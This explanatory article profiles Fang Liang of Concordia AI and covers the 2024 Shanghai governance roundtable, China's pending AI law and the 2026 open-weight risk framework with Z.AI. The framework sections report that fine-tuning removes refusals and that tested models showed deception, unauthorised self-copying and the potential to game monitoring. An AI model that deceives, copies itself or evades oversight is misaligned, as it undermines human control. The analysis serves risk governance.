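# Fang Liang (方亮) of Concordia AI: career and work in AI governance

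## Fang Liang's career and role at Concordia AI

Fang Liang (方亮) works on AI governance at Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing focused on the safety of advanced AI. AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company practices and international agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Fang was Senior Governance Lead in July 2024, and in November 2026 was one of eight contributors to a risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

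In Chinese order, the surname Fang comes before the given name Liang. Concordia AI's newsletter keeps this order and capitalises the surname ("FANG Liang"), while the 2026 framework uses the Western order, "Liang Fang". Both sources concern governance and link the person to Concordia AI, which is good reason to treat the two names as the same person's. The name alone would not be enough, because others share it, including a 方亮 at Nanjing Tech University who is a professor of materials science and works on shape-memory polymers.

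### Posts and credits by date

The earlier of the two dated records is Concordia AI's written account of a forum it held on July 5, 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. The account lists Fang as Senior Governance Lead and as chair of a roundtable on national approaches to AI governance. It does not describe the duties of the role.

The later record, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), lists Liang Fang as one of five contributors from Concordia AI, alongside Brian Tse, Oskar Galeev, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng. Another three contributors come from Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Such a framework is a developer's written procedure for identifying, measuring and limiting the serious risks of its models. This one covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer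 publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The credits do not include job titles or describe each person's work, so Fang's share in the text is unknown.

Searches in English and Chinese found no public account of Fang's education, earlier posts, date of joining Concordia AI, route into AI governance or current title. The 2024 title may well be out of date. Kwan Yee Ng, a colleague who was a Senior Program Manager at the time of the same forum, was overseeing the organisation's international safety and governance work by late 2026, as Maxwell reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

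### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse* profile. Concordia AI is a certified social enterprise, meaning a business that exists to serve a public purpose. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) described it as the only social enterprise in the country focused on AI safety and governance. An October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, refers to it as Concordia Consulting.

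Concordia AI gets some of its income from consulting. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclosed, as a potential conflict of interest, that it had received fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of that work related to their report. They also stated that Concordia AI is not affiliated with any government or political group and takes no funding from them. This is the organisation's own account, and they did not name the clients.

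Concordia AI is independent in this sense, but it does a good deal of work alongside official bodies. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry association that four central government departments oversee. Its most frequent partner on safety documents, Shanghai AI Lab, is a state-backed laboratory. Anyone trying to influence AI policy in China would probably need connections like these, but they are worth knowing about when reading Concordia AI's publications on Chinese policy.

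Its subject is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse used a slightly broader definition that included narrow systems in dangerous domains, such as models for bioengineering. They excluded the game-playing program AlphaGo because it was a low-risk narrow system, and GPT-3 because it was a general model already behind the frontier. Two kinds of risk recur in this work. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

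The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety, which is about harm that AI systems might cause through accidents or misuse, and AI security, which is about protecting the systems themselves from attack. Zhou, Ng and Tse translate it as "AI safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous, and they excluded topics such as data security and the protection of model weights from their study. A Chinese document with 安全 in its title may therefore have little to do with the risks that Concordia AI studies.

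In 2024 Concordia AI divided its work into advising on Chinese AI safety and governance, supporting the growth of technical safety research in China, and promoting international cooperation. As part of its advisory work, it had co-written a report on responsible open-sourcing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on). To support technical research, it had co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment at the Beijing Academy of AI's June 2023 conference and organised what it called China's first fellowship programme in the field. Its international work included publishing a fortnightly English newsletter, which then had just over 700 subscribers, and attending the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

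Since then Concordia AI has also taken on testing, running a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to evaluate the safety of leading models independently of their developers. In May 2026 its *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI released a second version of the platform at WAIC on July 19, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The forum at WAIC has also become a regular event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference mentions one that year, and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, took part in 2026.

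Concordia AI's contacts with American developers have grown closer. In October 2026 a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical and other staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to Maxwell, who drew on Politico's reporting. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI development if the United States agreed to do so too. Maxwell names only Tse and Ng, so the visit is evidence of the organisation's reach but not of Fang's involvement.

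### Colleagues and the division of work

Much more information is public about several of Fang's colleagues. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety and governance, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor biography for a Singapore conference on AI. Tse was later a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, and co-edited a book on global perspectives on AI governance for Tongji University Press. GovAI, a research centre where Tse is a policy affiliate, also lists advisory roles with WAIC and the national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology.

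Duan Yawen (段雅文) works on technical safety. Duan was Technical Program Manager in July 2024, and a year later appeared with Qi Guo among the contributors to a study of model risks by Shanghai AI Lab, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A mark beside both names identifies them as members of Concordia AI's technical staff. (The Zhou who leads that author list is Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director, and not Concordia AI's Jason Zhou.)

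Ng and Jason Zhou have worked mainly on international governance. Ng's responsibilities have included relations with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues (unofficial meetings between experts from different countries), according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* page. She also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. Before joining Concordia AI, she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University, where she earned a master's degree, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng* biography. Zhou previously researched Chinese policy on data security, cybersecurity and privacy at the US-China Business Council's Beijing office. His title at Concordia AI is International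 AI Governance Senior Research Manager, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou* page.

According to the programme of the July 2024 forum, Duan moderated the discussion of technical research, Tse the one on safety testing, and Zhou and Ng the sessions on international governance. Fang moderated the roundtable on what individual countries were doing. One afternoon's sessions can't establish how the organisation was structured, but they are consistent with Fang's title. Fang held a governance post, separate from the technical staff and apparently from the international team as well.

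### The main reports and their credits

Concordia AI released its first *State of AI Safety in China* report on October 23, 2023, according to its *AI Safety in China #4* newsletter. The report, about 160 pages long, was meant to correct what its writers saw as limited foreign understanding of Chinese work on AI safety. It covered topics including domestic regulation, China's part in international governance and technical safety research. Tse shared it with other participants at the Bletchley Park summit, and staff later briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. In Sixth Tone's coverage of the report, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said that momentum on safety in China was coming from laboratories and researchers as well as from policy.

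The second document was guidance for developers rather than a survey for outsiders. Concordia AI released it as a draft in Chinese on December 9, 2023, at the close of a session on frontier AI that it chaired at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety" lists possible practices for developers and reviews relevant Chinese and foreign policies. Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised the forum. At the session, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which security requirements become stricter as models become more dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned that frontier models might not be suitable for open release, though he thought neither full openness nor full closure would guarantee safety.

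Four institutions wrote that draft: Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab's AI Governance Research Center, and Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and Foundation Model Research Center. They were collecting comments from experts and planned to release a public version in 2024. The launch announcement names the institutions but no individual authors. It is not known whether Fang worked on the draft or was at Concordia AI by then, though best practices for developers would be a natural subject for a governance lead.

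Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote the next *State of AI Safety in China*, which came out on May 14, 2024. They thank "the entire Concordia AI team" for feedback and analytical support without listing its members, so Fang may have helped, but there is no record of it. Ng presented the findings on Chinese policy that October in a talk, *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), and she and Tse discussed the report in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*.

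This edition is a deck of 107 slides, and its most original part is a count of research papers. Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers on the safety of frontier models to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The average was nearly 15 a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. To identify the main research groups, they looked at the last two or three names on each paper, usually the people who guided the work, and required each group to have at least one such researcher with three or more papers. Eleven groups met this standard, most of them in universities. The earlier report listed 13 groups but used a much looser standard, so the drop does not mean that interest had fallen.

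They were less impressed by companies and laboratories. Shanghai AI Lab, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) had all published some account of their safety measures, but these dealt with following human intentions and preventing harmful or toxic content, and showed little testing for more severe risks. Concordia AI has since written risk management frameworks with two of the three. The 2024 slides also cover expert and public opinion, though the evidence on public opinion is weak. In the one new poll they discuss, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control, but more than two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and it was unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

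A 2026 edition appeared on July 14, 2026, with an interactive website. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, who write most of the newsletter's regular briefs, announced it. By then Concordia AI was also credited on the frameworks with Shanghai AI Lab, the first of which appeared in July 2025. Credit sometimes goes to the organisation rather than to individuals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update of the laboratory's risk study, thanks Concordia AI for its collaboration on the earlier work without naming any of its staff. The framework with Z.AI lists its contributors individually and is the only one of these publications known to carry Fang's name.

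## The 2024 Shanghai roundtable on national AI governance

Besides the framework, the only documented piece of Fang's work is the roundtable of July 5, 2024. It was a discussion among experts at Concordia AI's Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, part of WAIC. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the conference's opening. China also held a separate ministerial roundtable there, at which more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's review of the year.

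### The forum's four themes

The forum covered safety research, testing and guidance, as well as international governance, and Concordia AI published a summary of each topic. At Duan's roundtable on research, the panellists agreed that existing alignment methods, which aim to make a model act as its developers intend, could not yet ensure that models were safe. At Tse's roundtable on testing, participants thought the available tests were insufficient and ad hoc.

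Jason Zhou moderated a conversation on international governance between Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Both saw value in unofficial dialogue between experts. Ng moderated a larger panel on the same subject, where Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argued for "safety in parallel". Sheehan wanted Chinese and American specialists to compare good practice first, since their leaders might take longer to agree.

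Fang's theme, "AI Safety Guidance", dealt with individual countries' policies. It began with talks by Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, the French computer science institute; Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer; Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law; and Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Yingchun, deputy director of Shanghai AI Lab's governance research centre, joined for the roundtable. Concordia AI reported no remarks by Ruimin He in the roundtable, but in his talk he had advised policymakers to be humble about what they know, consult experts, keep up with the technology and stop treating innovation and regulation as opposites.

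### One third of research spending

Ji supported putting one third of AI research and development budgets into safety and assurance (checking that a system is as safe as its developer claims). Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed 10% at the same forum. Concordia AI gave no reasoning for either figure.

Anyone applying the proposal would first have to decide what counts as research and development. If 600 million of the company's 900 million yuan pays for computing power and the rest for staff, a third of the whole budget is 300 million, but a third of the staff budget is only 100 million. They would also have to decide whether the rule applies to each company or to the national total, because a country could reach one third through public laboratories while its leading developers spent very little.

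Safety spending is harder to define. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. If the company already spends 200 million yuan on this kind of work and may count all of it, it has met two thirds of Ji's target without changing anything. An auditor would need a list of qualifying activities and access to the accounts, and even then could confirm only how much the company had spent, not whether its models were any safer.

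Ji also praised AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit that Singapore has shared with its industry. Tests like these could show what the spending had achieved, but only for the risks they cover.

### The 45-degree law

Wang explained Shanghai AI Lab's "45-degree law", a principle for developing AI under which capability and safety should advance together at a ratio of roughly 1:1, so that safety does not fall behind in the race to innovate. The name refers to a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, where equal gains in both produce a line at 45 degrees.

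Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on both capability and safety. If its next version scores 50 on capability, its safety score should also rise to about 50. If the safety score reaches only 35, safety has gained 15 points while capability has gained 30. The ratio is then 0.5, and the line rises at about 27 degrees.

These numbers depend on the scales. If the testers scored safety out of 200 instead, the same improvement would count as 30 points and the developer would appear to comply. The ratio therefore means little until people agree on how much safety each unit of capability requires. That depends on how much risk they consider acceptable, which testing cannot determine.

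A second difficulty is that safety may start out behind capability. A model that begins with 50 for capability and 20 for safety can gain 30 points on both and still have the same 30-point gap. Closing that gap would require safety to advance faster than capability for a while. Taken strictly, the principle would also require a developer to hold capability back when safety research stalls, but Concordia AI did not report Wang saying so.

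Safety may not be a single quantity. In Concordia AI's 2026 monitoring, protection against misuse and protection against loss of control diverged. If the two were averaged, a developer could stay near the line while one of the dangers got worse.

In the session on testing, Wang's colleague Qiao Yu said that understanding of the risks of large models remained limited and called for more rigorous assessment, which gives some reason to doubt that the laboratory could measure the ratio in 2024. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the 45-degree law again in the forum's closing remarks, along with technical approaches such as training based on values and systems capable of reflection and counterfactual reasoning. These approaches might make models safer, but they do not provide a way to measure the ratio. As described at the forum, the law is more useful as a statement of priorities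 than as a rule that an outsider could check.

Even so, it requires progress on safety, while Ji's proposal requires only spending. A developer could meet Ji's target by spending a third of its budget on safety research that fails, and still fall well below the 45-degree line. It could also stay on the line without spending that much if it had a good, inexpensive safety method. Spending is easier to audit, but progress is the goal, so a regulator would probably want to know both.

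### The Chinese, French and American approaches

Zhang Linghan, also a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, called China a "leading follower" in AI, which seems to mean that it is ahead of most countries but behind the leader. She concluded that Chinese regulation had to both foster the technology's development and provide a reasonable framework of legal responsibility. She also wanted China's forthcoming national AI law to be a "calling card" for explaining the Chinese model of governance to the rest of the world.

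In her talk before the roundtable, Zhang had pointed out limitations of risk-based regulation and said that China was pursuing a values-based strategy. This meant separating immediate risks from uncertain future ones and considering short-term and long-term needs, from safe development to infrastructure.

Zhang had a personal interest in the subject because she had helped draft an unofficial AI law. The draft by Zhang and Yang, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It would also allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. The first article, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, lists technological innovation and the healthy development of the industry before regulation and national security among its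 purposes. Zhang defended much the same balance in Shanghai.

Her premise is now more out of date than her conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) says that the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 put Chinese models at the global frontier and gave the country's leaders new confidence. By July 2026 the official newspaper Legal Daily was calling China a leading country in AI technology and applications. But the government still intends the national law to be one for AI's "healthy development".

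Varoquaux described France's focus on open-source digital infrastructure and on narrowing the digital divide. Varoquaux's earlier talk on the findings of the French AI Commission helps explain this focus. The French list of four harms included excessive concentration of power in the AI industry, along with misinformation, privacy leaks and bias. Open-source software makes a country less dependent on a few large companies, though it does little to reduce misinformation.

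Nitzberg spoke about CHAI's cooperation with the US AI Safety Institute, which he described as a central body for tracking and measuring adverse events, or cases in which an AI system fails or causes harm. A central record could reveal that a fault which looks like an isolated accident to one company is common across the industry. But it would depend on companies reporting their failures in comparable terms, and it could only register harm after the event, which makes it a weak defence against a first catastrophe. In the preceding talk, Nitzberg had presented American policy as an attempt to promote the industry while protecting the public, and had disputed that capability and safety are necessarily at odds.

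### Fang's part in the discussion

Concordia AI reported none of Fang's questions or remarks, though the video recordings of the forum's speeches and remarks on its YouTube channel may include them. Chairing the session shows that Concordia AI trusted Fang with the subject, but not whether Fang agreed with Ji about spending or with Zhang about the law. Even a pointed question from the chair might only have been meant to draw a panellist out.

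A brief search by name found no other talk, article or interview in which Fang speaks personally, but it may well have missed Chinese-language material.

### The national AI law since 2024

The law that Zhang called forthcoming still did not exist in November 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that it planned to draft one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Scholars soon began writing their own versions. Concordia AI organised the English translation of an early one, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which Ng and Zhou edited.

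When Fang's panel met, an AI law seemed close. The State Council planned to submit a draft in 2024 to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). The scholars had also published a second version of their model law that April. It would have required licences only for AI activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for the rest.

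Officials were more cautious about timing in May 2026. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council had promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, kept the bill in research and drafting, with review to follow as circumstances allowed. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. The remarks quoted in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) included no date, and the article confirmed that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

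Zhejiang University launched another unofficial draft AI law on September 24, 2026, with 99 articles in eight chapters, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The drafters had spent nearly half a year on it and cut it down from 174 articles over five rounds of revision. Scholars told Caixin for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) that the drafters were trying to protect users while answering companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Caixin introduced the draft with the problems of training on illustrators' work without permission, liability for a chatbot's mistakes and remedies for victims of face-swapped videos, whereas much of the 2024 forum was concerned with loss-of-control risks. On October 15 Concordia AI's newsletter listed "expert draft AI Laws" among its topics, and the plural suggests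 that other drafts were circulating too.

Scholars disagree about how soon a single law should come. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences favoured rules for particular fields first and a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could amount to empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments can supply evidence for a better one later. Cities and provinces are already running such experiments, and the magazine Outlook (瞭望), in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), described their regulations as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wanted legislators to focus on a framework setting out the issues everyone in the industry must attend to and who decides what.

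The drawback of waiting is that the existing rules carry limited legal weight. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, require providers not to infringe intellectual property when they train models. But the lawyer Zeng Lin told Zhong (钟, 2026) in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* that these are departmental rules. Courts can use them to judge what care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for finding infringement. Zhi accepts part of this argument and would move some requirements, including safety assessments and the filing of algorithms with regulators, to a higher level of law.

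Yu Fei, a vice-president of Zhang's university, argued for systematic legislation at a Beijing seminar that The Beijing News covered in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). Yu said that scattered rules and inconsistent standards raise companies' costs, and that developers should bear responsibility in proportion to what they do and can control. This is close to the framework of legal responsibility that Zhang called for in 2024. Pan Weijiang, dean of law at Beihang University, told the same seminar that legislators should build on product liability and grade AI systems by risk. Pan's approach is much closer to the risk-based regulation whose limits Zhang stressed in Shanghai.

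## The 2026 risk management framework for open-weight models

The framework is voluntary guidance for developers deciding whether and how to publish the weights of a highly capable model. Tse and colleagues credit Fang but do not say which parts are Fang's work. They drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai during 2026, and Ng and Wagner were among those who gave feedback.

The document is a companion to a more general framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI first released in July 2025 and revised a year later. Both have the same six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results to decide on release, reducing the risks and governing the whole process. Many of the general rules assume that the developer keeps control of the model. The new framework identifies these rules and adapts them for models that anyone can download.

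### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block abusive customers, repair faults and switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. Z.AI's model card for its latest large model, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in a month. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

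Safeguards are also easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. According to Tse and colleagues, this takes only a small number of harmful examples, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Even harmless fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) can accidentally weaken the refusals. Only one skilled team needs to remove the safeguards, because it can post the altered copy for everyone else to download.

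Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, had few refusals to remove. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI (2026), a US government body that tests AI models, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks. The model seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

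Tse and colleagues do not oppose open release, which they say lets outside researchers check a developer's claims, lets hospitals and other users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and spreads control of AI beyond a few companies. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after American models' guardrails stopped them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

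### The risks covered

The framework covers misuse and accidents. Under misuse, Tse and colleagues write that developers can no longer see what users do, malicious actors face lower barriers, safeguards can be removed, and there is no enforceable way to label AI-generated content. They add that the largest models are expensive to run and modify, so the danger of misuse there comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The accident risks are that safeguards may be weakened unintentionally and that a flaw in one popular model may spread to many products, whose makers may never install the corrected version.

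The framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and promises to add it if such evidence appears. This choice is debatable because one of the flaws the framework warns might spread is an ability to game monitoring after deployment, and a model that evades oversight would be harder to correct if thousands of people held copies. Waiting for evidence is also risky when the release can't be undone.

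Hacking is the easiest risk to follow through the remaining stages because Z.AI faced it in August 2026. Its GLM-5.3 model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for about two weeks.

### Setting the threshold

A red line is an outcome that the developer must treat as unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. Tse and colleagues take both from the general framework and then consider how much extra margin an open model needs. They look at four things:

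- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and who oversees it, which for an open model could be anywhere and nobody;
- the threat source, from ordinary users with published tricks to organisations with resources like the developer's own;
- the enabling capability, or what the best-equipped attacker could get out of the model after modifying it;
- societal resilience, which for hacking would include how well organisations can detect attacks and recover from them.

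A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Because attackers can modify an open model, it should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose a closed model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on a hacking test, and attackers could add 15 points to an open model's score by fine-tuning it. An open model that scores 45 on release could then reach 60, and the lack of oversight might justify setting the limit below 45.

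These numbers are only illustrative, since the framework has no numerical thresholds for open models and no formula for combining the four factors. Reviewers have to make an overall judgement, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model. Tse and colleagues also write that a model may be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it, but published weights reach every society at once. A developer who took this seriously would have to set the limit for the least prepared societies, and the framework has no guidance on whether to do so.

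### Testing before release

Before a model exists, developers should estimate how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models get bigger. Before release, they should try to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or using other methods, because an ordinary test of the finished model shows only the minimum that an attacker could achieve. For hacking, they could train a copy to stop refusing and to write better attacks, then run the security tests on that copy.

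Developers should also measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at their level needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below it needs only lighter checks.

GLM-5.3 is hard to place in one of these groups. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026. The cautious choice would be to classify it by its stronger result, on CyberGym,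 since a skilled criminal could use the model to find a flaw and then write the attack themselves.

People disagreed about the danger at the time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that such alarm might be excessive, because American and British government testers had found that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But in Z.AI's own tests on the benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so Kimi K3's results are weak reassurance about GLM-5.3.

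Marginal risk has its own weakness, which is that each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of small increases in risk could therefore add up to a large one without any single release looking serious. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but they do not say how large an increase should stop a release.

The framework also recommends that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training alone raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. A developer that relied on the older model's safety assessment would have missed this increase.

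### The release decision

The test results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, as long as the risk would stay acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through its own servers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

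Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release, but do not say which zone the model was in. Vetted security partners first tried it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through its own service and finally published the weights.

A staged release only makes sense if something improves between the stages. Z.AI said it would use the delay to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, which included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. But anyone running the published weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and further training can undo the refusals. Z.AI acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios.

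The delay may have been more useful to defenders. Z.AI said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Attackers can't use the weights to exploit flaws that are fixed before the release. But two weeks is a short time to fix software that so many organisations run.

### Safeguards that last

Most of the usual safeguards for a model in the yellow zone, such as checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, depend on the developer running the model. Tse and colleagues therefore put more weight on measures taken before release. They regard removing dangerous material from the training data as one of the most durable defences, because users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In the studies they cite, models trained this way resisted malicious fine-tuning far better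 than models patched afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information by letting the model search for it.

This defence suits biology better than hacking. A model needs to understand security flaws to fix them, and Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended the model to improve so much at exploiting them.

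Attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have done worse. Researchers have reversed some of the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other proposals include separating dangerous abilities into modules the developer can withhold, and encrypting the weights so the model runs only with permission, but nobody has shown that either works at frontier scale. For hacking, a developer's main remaining safeguards are probably choosing what to train and when to publish.

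### After release

The developer can no longer see most of what happens to the model, so it must rely on indirect signs. It can examine altered copies on public websites, exchange warnings with other companies and study how people abuse similar models that companies host on their own servers. If criminals adapted GLM-5.3 to break into company networks, Z.AI might discover a copy they had posted and the hosting site could take it down, but neither could remove a copy on the criminals' own computers.

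Much of the responsibility therefore passes to hosting sites and to companies that build on the model. Tse and colleagues want these companies to have their own safety procedures, and suggest that hosting sites check users' identities and monitor use. They accept that restrictions in the original licence often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. They also consider it unsettled who should be liable when a modified model causes harm. Under European rules, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its legal provider, which partly settles the question.

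### The 2025 framework and its results

The July 2025 framework also used red and yellow lines and the three zones, but its analysis had three parts: deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Societal resilience was added later. The 2025 framework was also broader, covering loss of control and the systemic risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Fang's part in it, if any, is unconfirmed. The accompanying technical report credits Duan, Guo and Weibing Wang of Concordia AI, but not Fang.

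That report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 18 models and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people. Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or copying themselves without permission. The report proposed a numerical warning level for self-copying, a safety score of 0.4, which is more precise than anything in the 2026 framework.

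Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical evaluation. It could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and many had extensive knowledge of potentially dangerous science but inadequate safeguards. The result was provisional because a firmer one would have required more detailed study of how people might use that knowledge to cause harm. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* update of February 2026 covered five areas, which did not include biology or chemistry.

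Only thirteen months after the report placed every model below the yellow line for hacking, Z.AI was delaying a release because of its model's hacking ability.

### The trouble with voluntary commitments

The main objection to all these frameworks is that they are voluntary. A developer can help write a strict procedure and drop it when a competitor releases a better model. Even companies that publish their own frameworks tend to promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave them low scores.

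China's record with voluntary commitments gives little reason for confidence. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. They promised safety teams, testing and greater transparency about their models. An official website then listed 43 common ways of carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found these disclosures too generic to show much about what individual companies were doing. Outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies had kept their promises.

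Tse and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They present the framework as a starting point for standards and mention binding rules elsewhere, including European requirements that developers of the riskiest open models test them and report serious incidents. They also argue that openness makes outside scrutiny possible. Anyone can test an open model, but they can't tell from the weights whether the developer ran the recommended tests before release or ignored the results.

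### Whether Z.AI has adopted the framework

Z.AI helped write the framework, which consists of recommendations to developers in general. It contains no statement that Z.AI has adopted the framework and does not commit the company to applying the recommendations to its next model.

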